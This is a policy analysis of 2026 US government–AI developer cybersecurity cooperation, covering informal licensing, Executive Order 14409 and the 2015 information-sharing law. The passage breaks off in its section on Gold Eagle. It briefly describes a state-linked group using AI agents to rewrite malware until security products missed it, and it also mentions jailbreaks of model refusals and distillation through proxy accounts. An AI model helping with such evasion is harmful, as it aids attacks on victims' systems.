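# Government-Industry Cooperation on AI Cybersecurity and the Risk of Informal AI Governance

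## What governments and AI developers share on cybersecurity, and when sharing becomes governing

Governments and AI companies cooperate on cybersecurity, the protection of computer systems against intrusion, theft and sabotage. The most important companies here are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States, these companies tell the government about attacks and software flaws, let officials test models before release, and hear advice on who should get a powerful model first. Officials pass some information back, and the law requires hardly any of this cooperation.

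Governments can come to use the same contacts to steer the companies. Informal governance means steering what companies do through requests, deals or threats, without a statute or published rule. Some writers call it de facto regulation. The most debated form in 2026 was de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government approval before releasing a model although no law requires a licence.

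### Why each side needs the other

A frontier developer can see how customers use its models, so it is often the first to notice when a hacker uses one. It also knows before anyone else what an unreleased model can do. But it has no intelligence service, and it is an attractive target for states that have one. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that the few private labs building frontier AI face threats from nation-states that no single company can handle, and that governments should therefore share classified threat intelligence with them. The industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for the paper ranked sharing information and incident reports as the second most important priority for AI security, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Several of the authors work for security firms that could profit from the paper's advice,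 though that conflict of interest bears more on its calls for audits and outside testing than on its call for intelligence sharing.

A White House memo of 23 April 2026 shows what such help might look like. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models, which means training cheaper models on their answers. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the administration planned to give AI companies intelligence on the campaigns, including the tactics involved. Defense One (2026) added that officials wanted the companies to coordinate their defences. Each company sees only the accounts on its own service, so a campaign spread over several developers may look minor to each of them.

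The government, by contrast, knows a good deal about attackers but does not build frontier models. It has an enormous number of systems to defend, from military networks to the tax office, and it also worries about rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that cannot afford much security of their own. If it wants to defend those systems with the best models, it has to get the models from the companies.

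### Four kinds of exchange

Governments and AI developers share data on who is attacking, with what tools, and against whom. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group whose methods match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The group used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to automate much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Whenever a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the product missed it. Anthropic disrupted the operation and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which left that judgement to the company.

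Second, governments and AI developers share reports of software flaws, or vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that an attacker can exploit. A report is useful to both defenders and attackers until somebody fixes the flaw. In spring 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. A single report like this can be handled without government, but thousands raise the question of who checks them and which flaws get fixed first. The White House (2026) responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that takes in reports of flaws from across industry and sets priorities for repair.

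The third thing they share is early access to models. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see the model's full capabilities.

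The fourth is advice on who gets a model first, which is harder to call an "exchange". In late April Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to roughly 70 more companies and organisations. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, cite an administration official who confirmed that the White House had told the company it disagreed. One reported reason was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use. If that report is right, the officials were partly protecting the government's own access. Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that computing power was "not a constraint" and that talks about bringing in others were collaborative. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, after what Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*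 (2026) describes as several weeks of close work with partners, the security industry and the US government. So the objection did not keep the group small, but nobody outside the talks can say whether Anthropic could have gone ahead in April over the White House's opposition.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

All four exchanges existed in some form before 2026, but Mythos Preview made them urgent. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it had no plans for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's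 servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders this ability first. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number of high- or critical-severity flaws found by 22 May at more than 10,000. Verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws now took longer than finding them, and required coordination among organisations that do not normally work together.

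Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, quickly called in the heads of large financial firms to discuss what the model meant for banks, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI soon offered a model of similar ability, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to its own chosen group.

The government's dealings with Anthropic were awkward because the two were in court. Earlier in the year they had fallen out over how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Officials still wanted Mythos, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes talks about using the model inside the federal government while the effort to exclude Anthropic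 continued. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials on 17 April at the White House, which called the meeting "productive and constructive". The episode is strong evidence that the government needed the company, and it gave the company clear reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

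### How Executive Order 14409 came about

Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licensing scheme like the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines. Others in the administration, and much of the industry, objected. The resulting draft was far milder. It directed the government to harden its own networks, and proposed a clearinghouse for software flaws and a voluntary framework for giving officials early access to the most capable models.

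President Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May alongside technology executives, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already on their flights. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review could become de facto licensing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to Trump in the preceding hours. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

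Less than two weeks later, Trump signed an order after all (Associated Press, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June 2026, nearly identical to the draft he had rejected. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) notes one change: the government's early access to a model fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. Both versions said the testing provisions could not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

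The work fell to several bodies:

- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cyber policy across the government.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also in the White House, advises the president on technology and issued the April memo on distillation.
- The Treasury Department leads the clearinghouse.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure.
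- The National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency within the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of hacking ability.
- The Commerce Department administers export controls on technology and, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), houses CAISI.

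Treasury's inclusion on this list puzzled people. CSIS points out that most of the government's cyber expertise is in agencies that have only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provided no new money and did not define a covered frontier model. That left officials with much to settle later, in private, with the companies.

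### Telling cooperation from control

The word "voluntary" in an official document settles little. Four questions give a better idea of whether an arrangement still deserves it.

1. Can a company refuse without penalty? The penalty need not appear in the request, or have any formal connection with it. On 26 June OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 models as a limited preview at the government's request, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the first request of its kind before a launch. Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the first event as an implicit threat behind the second. That is an inference about motive, though a reasonable one.

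2. Is there a published rule? A company that can read the rule knows what officials want before it builds the model, and its rivals can check that they get the same treatment. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in June that nobody knew the requirements for release, the administration included. In August officials and the leading developers agreed on the testing framework that the order had called for, and kept it private, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) both report. Some secrecy makes sense, since a public hacking benchmark would help attackers. It is harder to see why the procedure and the deadlines need it.

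3. Can anyone challenge a decision? A company can usually take a regulation to court. A phone call leaves much less to appeal against. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, contains the usual clause denying that it creates rights anyone can enforce against the government. Outsiders are worse off than the developers. A small firm missing from the list of trusted partners, the organisations that receive a model before its general release, may never learn why.

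4. Does the arrangement end? Emergency measures tend to outlive the emergency unless somebody writes in a date. Under the order the government's first look lasts up to 30 days, but Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that no limit applies to the next stage, when only trusted partners have the model. The order itself has no expiry date.

The first question matters most, because if a company really can refuse without penalty, a secret and open-ended arrangement is only a minor problem. It is also the hardest question for outsiders to answer, since a company's compliance doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused. The other three are easier to check against documents. An arrangement that fails all three gives officials plenty of room to punish a refusal without anyone noticing.

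### Why both camps worry

Some people who want more regulation of AI welcome informal pressure as better than nothing, and some who want less prefer it to a statute. Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft order as a modest step whose drawbacks were worth accepting. They warned that without it, government access would continue through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case.

Opponents of regulation object that informal power has no clear limits, whereas a statute at least restricts what officials may demand. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntary nature a "continuing fiction", as Lennett reports, and feared that control over model security could spread to other matters, including the content models may produce.

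Those who want stronger rules object instead that voluntary arrangements give the public no dependable protection, because a company can walk away from its promise and officials can drop a demand as privately as they made it. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Officials can also use the same discretion against a company they dislike. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary on the June export controls, accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases but calls the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact.

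The two camps have acted together at least once. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish the testing framework. The Center for American Progress and Public Citizen signed it, as did R Street and Americans for Prosperity, which usually oppose new regulation. The signatories accepted that some portions might have to stay secret. They agreed only on publication, and would surely disagree about what the framework should contain.

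### Main events of 2026

The table also includes the broad release of GPT-5.6 and the start of Gold Eagle. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported the release just before the launch, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the start of Gold Eagle to 14 July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
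| 17 April | White House officials meet Anthropic's chief executive |
| 23 April | White House memo promises AI companies more information on foreign copying campaigns |
| 29 April | Official confirms White House opposition to wider Mythos access |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 21 May | Trump postpones the executive order |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409; Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations |
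| 12 June | Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models |
| 26 June | OpenAI starts GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request |
| 9 July | Date OpenAI set for the broad release of GPT-5.6, after White House clearance |
| 14 July | White House launches Gold Eagle |
| 4 August | White House and leading developers meet on the testing framework, which stays unpublished |
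| 9 September | Coalition asks Trump to publish the framework |
| September | Large AI companies make the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House |
| 6 October | Anthropic begins moving Project Glasswing members into a wider access programme for security professionals |

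## The 2015 information-sharing law: its limits on government use and its expiry date

Two of the exchanges between developers and government, attack data and reports of software flaws, are much older than frontier AI. Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act) to cover them. It lets companies share such information with the government and one another, and it limits the purposes for which officials may use what they receive. The law does not address early access to models. But Congress was trying to let officials learn a company's secrets without giving them leverage over it, a problem that the arrangements of 2026 mostly leave unsolved.

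Before 2015, a company that reported a weakness in its own systems risked exposing secrets to competitors, drawing antitrust scrutiny, and being sued by shareholders. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000 as an early example of the harm that can follow when information isn't shared. An information-sharing body for financial firms knew about the virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus reached an estimated 10 percent of the world's internet-connected devices. The commentary does not show that legal fears kept the body from alerting the agencies, so the case is better evidence that sharing matters than that the law discouraged it.

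The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) sets out the conditions for the Act's protections. The information must be a cyber threat indicator, meaning information that describes or identifies a threat to a computer system, or a "defensive measure", such as a firewall rule that blocks malicious traffic. The company's purpose in sharing it must be to protect systems or data. Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal details that it knows are not directly related to the threat. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also lists a duty to secure the information against unauthorized access. A company that misses a condition has not necessarily broken the law, but it loses the Act's protection and would need another law to protect it.

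### The limit on regulation and enforcement

Under section 1504(d)(5)(D) of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, no federal, state, tribal or local government may use information provided under the Act "to regulate, including an enforcement action, the lawful activities of any non-Federal entity". Suppose a developer tells CISA that hackers got into its network through a badly configured server. If running the server that way was lawful, no regulator may use the report to open a case against the developer. The limit also protects the developer's cloud provider, because it covers everyone outside the federal government, whether or not they shared the information.

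The word "lawful" leaves a gap. If the report shows that the company broke a rule, the company has to fall back on a broader restriction a few lines earlier in the U.S. Code. Section 1504(d)(5)(A) lists the purposes for which federal officials may use shared information at all, and the next subparagraph forbids any other use. The permitted purposes are:

- a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning the protection of an information system or the data on it;
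- identifying a threat, its source or a security flaw;
- dealing with a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm;
- dealing with a serious threat to a minor;
- preventing or prosecuting certain crimes, including fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

The list does not include national security in general or the supervision of AI companies. But "cybersecurity purpose" is a broad term. An official who wanted to hold back a model because of its hacking ability could plausibly argue that doing so protects information systems.

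The use limit might not stop that official either. Congress wrote it to restrict regulation and enforcement, and a phone call asking a company to delay a launch is arguably neither. A court could decide that a request backed by a threat counts as regulating, but the Act does not define "regulate". This is a serious weakness if the concern is informal governance, because the limit applies most clearly to formal action.

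The limit also applies only to information that a company provides under the Act. Section 1507(a) leaves officials free to use the same information if they lawfully get it another way. If a government tester learns of a weakness while evaluating a model under a separate agreement, any restriction on using that knowledge has to come from the agreement.

### How wide the regulatory exception is

The Act does allow shared information to "inform the development or implementation of regulations" on information systems, provided the regulator has authority "specifically relating to" preventing or mitigating cyber threats. According to the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice, the drafters saw this as a narrow exception to ensure that regulators understand the threats facing their sector. A second exception covers only the Act's own procedures.

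The exception is narrow in some respects. The word "specifically" should exclude an agency with only general powers over, say, unfair business practices. "Inform" suggests learning from reports rather than acting against the company that made one. "Implementation" is looser, since it covers writing guidance under an existing rule and perhaps deciding which firms to inspect first. The best argument against extending the word to penalties is that Congress named enforcement actions in the ban but not in the exception. Even so, a company could report a weakness, see the report contribute to a new security requirement two years later, and have no grounds for complaint under the Act.

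This exception matters more to a bank or a power company than to a frontier developer. No federal law requires a licence to release a model, and under section 1507(l) the Act creates no regulatory power of its own. The exception also fits export controls poorly, because they rest on authority over what foreigners may obtain, not specifically over cyber threats.

### Refusing to share

The Act also keeps sharing voluntary; limits on use would achieve little if officials could demand the information. Under section 1507(h) of the U.S. Code, headed "Anti-tasking restriction", nothing in the Act permits a federal agency to require a company to provide information, to withhold its own threat data from companies that give none in return, or to make a grant, contract or purchase depend on a company's providing an indicator. Section 1507(i) adds that nothing in the Act makes a company liable for choosing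 not to take part. Under section 1505(c), the Act creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning received.

The limit on use is a direct command that governments "shall not" use the information to regulate. The provisions on refusal are weaker. They all begin "Nothing in this subchapter shall be construed", so they only govern how the Act is read. An agency cannot cite the Act as its authority for demanding data, but the Act does not remove any authority the agency has from another source. Section 1507(d) leaves every other legal duty to report in place, and section 1504(c)(1)(E) expressly allows for companies that provide indicators under "a statutory or authorized contractual requirement". A military contract that required a supplier to report attacks would presumably still apply.

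Congress has since created one such duty through the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires certain organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The rule that would put the 2022 law into effect missed its October 2025 deadline. It has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also lists an option for Congress to make some companies share threat data under the 2015 Act itself. Its examples include cybersecurity firms, cloud providers and hospitals, but not AI developers.

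A developer considering refusal may fear other penalties more than liability. An official might give a contract to a friendlier rival without saying why, or delay an unrelated approval. The law's provision on contracts helps only if someone can show that the award depended on sharing an indicator. It does not apply when an agency makes a contract depend on early access to an unreleased model, because such access is not an indicator.

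### Secrecy, lawsuits and competitors

The remaining protections mainly make sharing safe for companies. Under section 1504(d)(3), officials must withhold shared indicators from anyone who requests them under the Freedom of Information Act or a state equivalent. Shared trade secrets keep their legal protection. A company can also share information while a decision is pending without triggering the usual rules on private ("ex parte") contacts with the officials making it.

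Under these rules, a journalist could not use a records request to get a report that an official had misused to pressure a developer. Sections 1503 to 1507 give the developer no right to sue over the misuse, though a company facing an enforcement action could presumably raise the use limit in its defence. Congress relied instead on audits, penalties for officials who knowingly break the rules, and inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. The inspectors general must report every two years on whether officials used shared information appropriately, and must publish the unclassified part. The Congressional Research Service reports that their recent reviews found no case of personal information shared in violation of the Act. That is reassuring about privacy, the main worry in 2015, but it is little evidence of whether officials have pressured companies.

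Section 1505(b) gives private companies strong protection from lawsuits by requiring courts to promptly dismiss any case against them for sharing or receiving an indicator. To be protected when sharing with the government, a company normally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which accepts indicators by automated feed, web form, or email to CISA. Exceptions cover follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared and a regulated company's talks with its own federal regulator. Because AI developers deal with many agencies, a developer could easily make the mistake of sending an indicator straight to CAISI or the NSA. The developer would keep the Act's other protections but lose this one, even if the agency forwarded the indicator to Homeland Security at once.

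The official channel also has a drawback, because Homeland Security automatically relays what it receives to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The president may not choose the Pentagon or the NSA to run an additional channel, but the Pentagon still gets the data. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was in 2026, could not use this channel without the Pentagon receiving what it shared.

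The immunity covers sharing information about an incident but not the incident itself, so if hackers steal customers' data from a developer, those customers can still sue the developer over the theft.

Antitrust law is the other worry, because the companies sharing information compete with each other. Section 1503(e) of the U.S. Code exempts private companies from antitrust law when they share indicators or help each other against a threat for cybersecurity purposes. Under section 1507(e), the exemption does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. Two developers may therefore warn each other about a hacking group, but they would need some other legal protection if they also agreed to postpone their next models because of it.

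### What an AI developer could share under the Act

Suppose a frontier developer catches a hacking group using its model to break into companies. After closing the group's accounts, the developer has four things the government might want: the addresses of the group's servers, an unpatched flaw in another company's software, the group's chat logs, and the results of the developer's tests of the model's hacking ability. The definitions in section 650 of the U.S. Code (2024) cover some of these more clearly than others.

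According to CNAS, Homeland Security's November 2025 update to its guidance does not mention AI, and companies are unsure which AI issues the Act covers. The guidance also has no legal force. Any answer for the harder items has to come from the wording of the statute, and a court might read it differently.

The server addresses clearly count as indicators, because the definition includes "malicious cyber command and control", the methods attackers use to direct machines they have broken into. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice give the addresses of servers that control a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, as an example of what a company may share. The developer could share an address even if it belonged to an innocent person whose computer the group had taken over, because the address is directly related to the threat.

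The unpatched flaw also qualifies, because a "security vulnerability" is any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, even if nobody has exploited it yet. But section 1507(g) leaves private agreements intact, so a developer that found the flaw while working for the software's owner under a confidentiality clause would still have to comply with that clause.

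The Act is less clear about what officials might do with the flaw. The permitted purposes seem to bar an intelligence agency from keeping it for its own hacking, which is hard to describe as protecting information systems. But under section 1507(c), nothing in the Act affects authorized intelligence activities. Because these provisions support different answers, a cautious developer would tell the software's owner first.

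Suppose instead that the flaw is in the model, and the group has found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past the model's refusals. Whether the jailbreak counts depends on whether the refusals are a "security control", which the statute defines to cover measures that protect an information system against unauthorized interference. A refusal to write malware protects other people's systems, so there is a decent argument that it qualifies, though Congress obviously wasn't thinking of anything like it.

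Only parts of the chat logs qualify. The developer could extract and share a passage in which the group works out how to exploit a particular flaw, because it describes a method of attack. Sharing the whole archive would be harder to justify. The guidance warns that the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, or network logs shared in bulk, probably include much that is not an indicator, and it asks for particular care with content that users have written. The logs may also contain stolen records about the victims. The developer could describe the kind of data the group took, but would normally have to leave out the victims' names.

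The company would also need to separate attackers from people who only broke its rules. An action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" is not a cybersecurity threat, and neither is speech that the First Amendment protects. A customer who asked how a famous virus worked, in breach of the developer's usage policy, may have only violated the terms of service. The Act lets the company share qualifying logs "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides privacy statutes. If the logs do not qualify, those statutes still apply and the company has no immunity.

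The developer's own test results are the item least clearly covered by the Act. Any specific flaw the tests found in real software is an indicator. But suppose the tests showed that the model could take over a simulated company network in six attempts out of ten. On a plain reading, that score is not an indicator, because it describes what a tool can do, while the Act defines a threat as an action, on or through an information system, that may lead to unauthorized harm.

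However, the definition could be read to cover the model's abilities. It ends with a catch-all for "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", and under the guidance, background may count if it is necessary to describe a threat. Once a hacking group has used the model, the model's abilities are part of the description of that group's attack. This argument is reasonable in the example, but much weaker for a model that nobody outside the company has used, because there is no attack to describe.

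The Act therefore protects developers most firmly when they share the information that poses the least risk to them, such as a list of server addresses. A test score, unlike a server address, might give officials a reason to hold back a model, and it is the item most likely to fall outside the Act's limit on government use.

### Copying a model by querying it

Distillation, or copying a model by training another on its answers, raises a similar problem. Developers have good reason to share information about distillation campaigns, but it is unclear whether the Act protects them when they do.

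People can run a distillation campaign without breaking into anything, by opening accounts, asking a very large number of questions and saving the answers. If this only breaches the terms of service, the developer faces the same exclusion that causes it problems with chat logs. The developer could argue that the exclusion refers to "consumer" terms, while large campaigns may run through business accounts. It could also argue that fake identities and proxy accounts look like a way of defeating a security control. And Congress included trade-secret crimes among the permitted uses of shared data, which suggests that it had the theft of know-how in mind. A lawyer could make this case, but a general counsel might not want to be the first to test it.

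Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which member companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the Act's existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". But when asked, in effect, whether Congress should still update them for things like distillation attacks, he answered "Absolutely". He wanted Congress to renew the Act unchanged for a medium term and revise it during that time.

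Daniel also co-wrote the CNAS commentary, which makes the more definite proposal that Congress explicitly protect the sharing of unusual query patterns, abuse of the interfaces that software uses to reach a model, and signs of coordinated extraction. This would remove much of the doubt. It would also let companies report more customer behaviour to the government despite privacy law. Academic researchers and others with innocent reasons for asking a model thousands of similar questions would want a narrow definition of what can be shared.

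Others besides Daniel want more clarity. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, reports that several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts also told GAO that uncertainty over liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

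### How the expiry date has worked

The Act has a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Section 1510 of the U.S. Code set the date at 30 September 2025, almost ten years after enactment. Supporters of such clauses usually argue that they make lawmakers review a programme before it becomes permanent. Congress instead attached short extensions to spending bills. The table draws on Bureaucracy Times, whose dates for the lapses come from CISA; on Inside Privacy (2026) for the February renewal; and on *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) for the September renewal.

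| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act's original term ends |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | First lapse, about six weeks |
| November 2025 | Congress extends the Act to 30 January 2026 |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Second lapse, about three days |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law extends the Act to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill extends it to 11 December 2026 |

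Hardly anyone involved wanted the Act to end. The Trump administration's cyber officials asked Congress for a straightforward renewal, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Thirty-five business groups made the same request in a letter of 1 November 2026, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack.

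The obstacle was Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He would accept a long renewal only with his amendment against government pressure over online speech. CNAS adds that he has also sought to remove the liability protections. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA. Paul objects to the agency's earlier dealings with social media companies. The Act and the agency share an acronym, and two of the renewal bills would rename the Act.

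Most of the rival bills in Roll Call's account would run to 2035 and differ in what else they do:

- Peters's first bill extends the Act unchanged.
- His second, from the government shutdown of autumn 2025, renames the Act and applies the liability protections retroactively to the lapse.
- A House bill from Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, renames the Act and makes selected changes. His committee approved it unanimously in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by October 2026.

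The House also put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill, which it passed on 22 July 2026. The Senate's version does not include an extension. That left the matter to negotiators from the two chambers, which is why the business groups addressed their letter to the armed services committees.

### What the lapses did to sharing

One alarming forecast, from a legislative staffer quoted by CNAS, was that expiry might cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* was more measured, and found that the legal risk would rise most for sharing among private companies. This makes sense because the antitrust exemption matters most there.

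Daniel saw much milder effects than the commentary he co-wrote had forecast. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He said the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more, and that the fight over renewal had distracted people from other cyber policy. He did see fewer alerts from CISA and less detail from NIST on newly found flaws, but attributed both to staff and budget cuts.

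Daniel's impression is not conclusive, though he is well placed to notice a collapse in sharing and, as an advocate of renewal, had no obvious reason to play one down. His remark also doesn't really refute the staffer's forecast, which was about the law ending. The law instead lapsed twice, once for six weeks and once for three days, and renewal was likely throughout, so companies had little reason to end their existing contracts and working relationships. A count of indicators shared before, during and after the long lapse would be a better test, and one may eventually appear because the inspectors general have to report such figures.

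If some companies never began to share, as Daniel suspects, that would be hard to see in any count of existing members. It would also be a particular problem among AI developers, many of which are new to this kind of exchange. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that the run of short renewals and lapses makes it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the Act or plan around it. Uncertainty about the law is not the only obstacle, though. GAO found that agencies reported long-standing barriers to sharing for 2016 to 2022, when the Act was in force without interruption.

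The episode is discouraging about expiry dates in one respect, which is that the government loses very little when the Act lapses. Officials can still ask for information and companies can still give it, and the Congressional Research Service thinks Homeland Security might be able to keep its automated system running under other laws. Companies lose the use limit, the secrecy and the immunity for anything they share from then on, though information shared earlier stays protected under section 1510(b). A sunset clause on a government power pushes officials to justify the power, but this one put the pressure on the people the Act protects and gave a strong bargaining position to a senator who wanted something else.

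The expiry date also produced little review. Congress extended the Act three times without updating its definitions to account for AI, though the approaching deadline did prompt Garbarino's committee to work through a revised bill. Paul's subject, government pressure on private companies, matters, and he might have had no way to force it onto the agenda without an expiring law to block. But a deadline gives leverage to anyone who can block renewal, whether or not their concern has much to do with the law.

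On 8 December 2026, the Act was three days from expiring. That day the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and briefly extend the Act again, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). Paul will stop chairing the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. His likely successor, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, co-sponsors Peters's bill to extend the Act unchanged for ten years.

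## Gold Eagle: pooling the software flaws that AI finds

The 2015 Sharing Act can protect a company that reports a software flaw, but someone still has to deal with the report. Long before AI, researchers and software companies developed a custom for this called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software) privately and keeps quiet while the vendor writes a patch. They then publish together, so that users learn of the flaw and the patch at the same time.

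Some flaws need a go-between because the vendor does not answer or the faulty code is in dozens of products. CISA offers to fill that role through its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. It collects the report, studies the flaw with the vendor, coordinates the patch and gives users time to install it before publishing an advisory and an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. Publicity is most of the leverage CISA has over a private vendor. If a vendor stays silent or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, the agency may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to make contact, even without a patch.

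### More flaws than anyone can fix

This custom works when people find flaws slowly. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, looked at Anthropic's public dashboard of AI-found flaws in July 2026. She reported in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws (about 6 percent) had patches. She also complained that Anthropic was not keeping the dashboard current, so more may have been patched. She thinks AI now produces reports far faster than people can validate and repair the flaws, and that open-source maintainers are overwhelmed by them.

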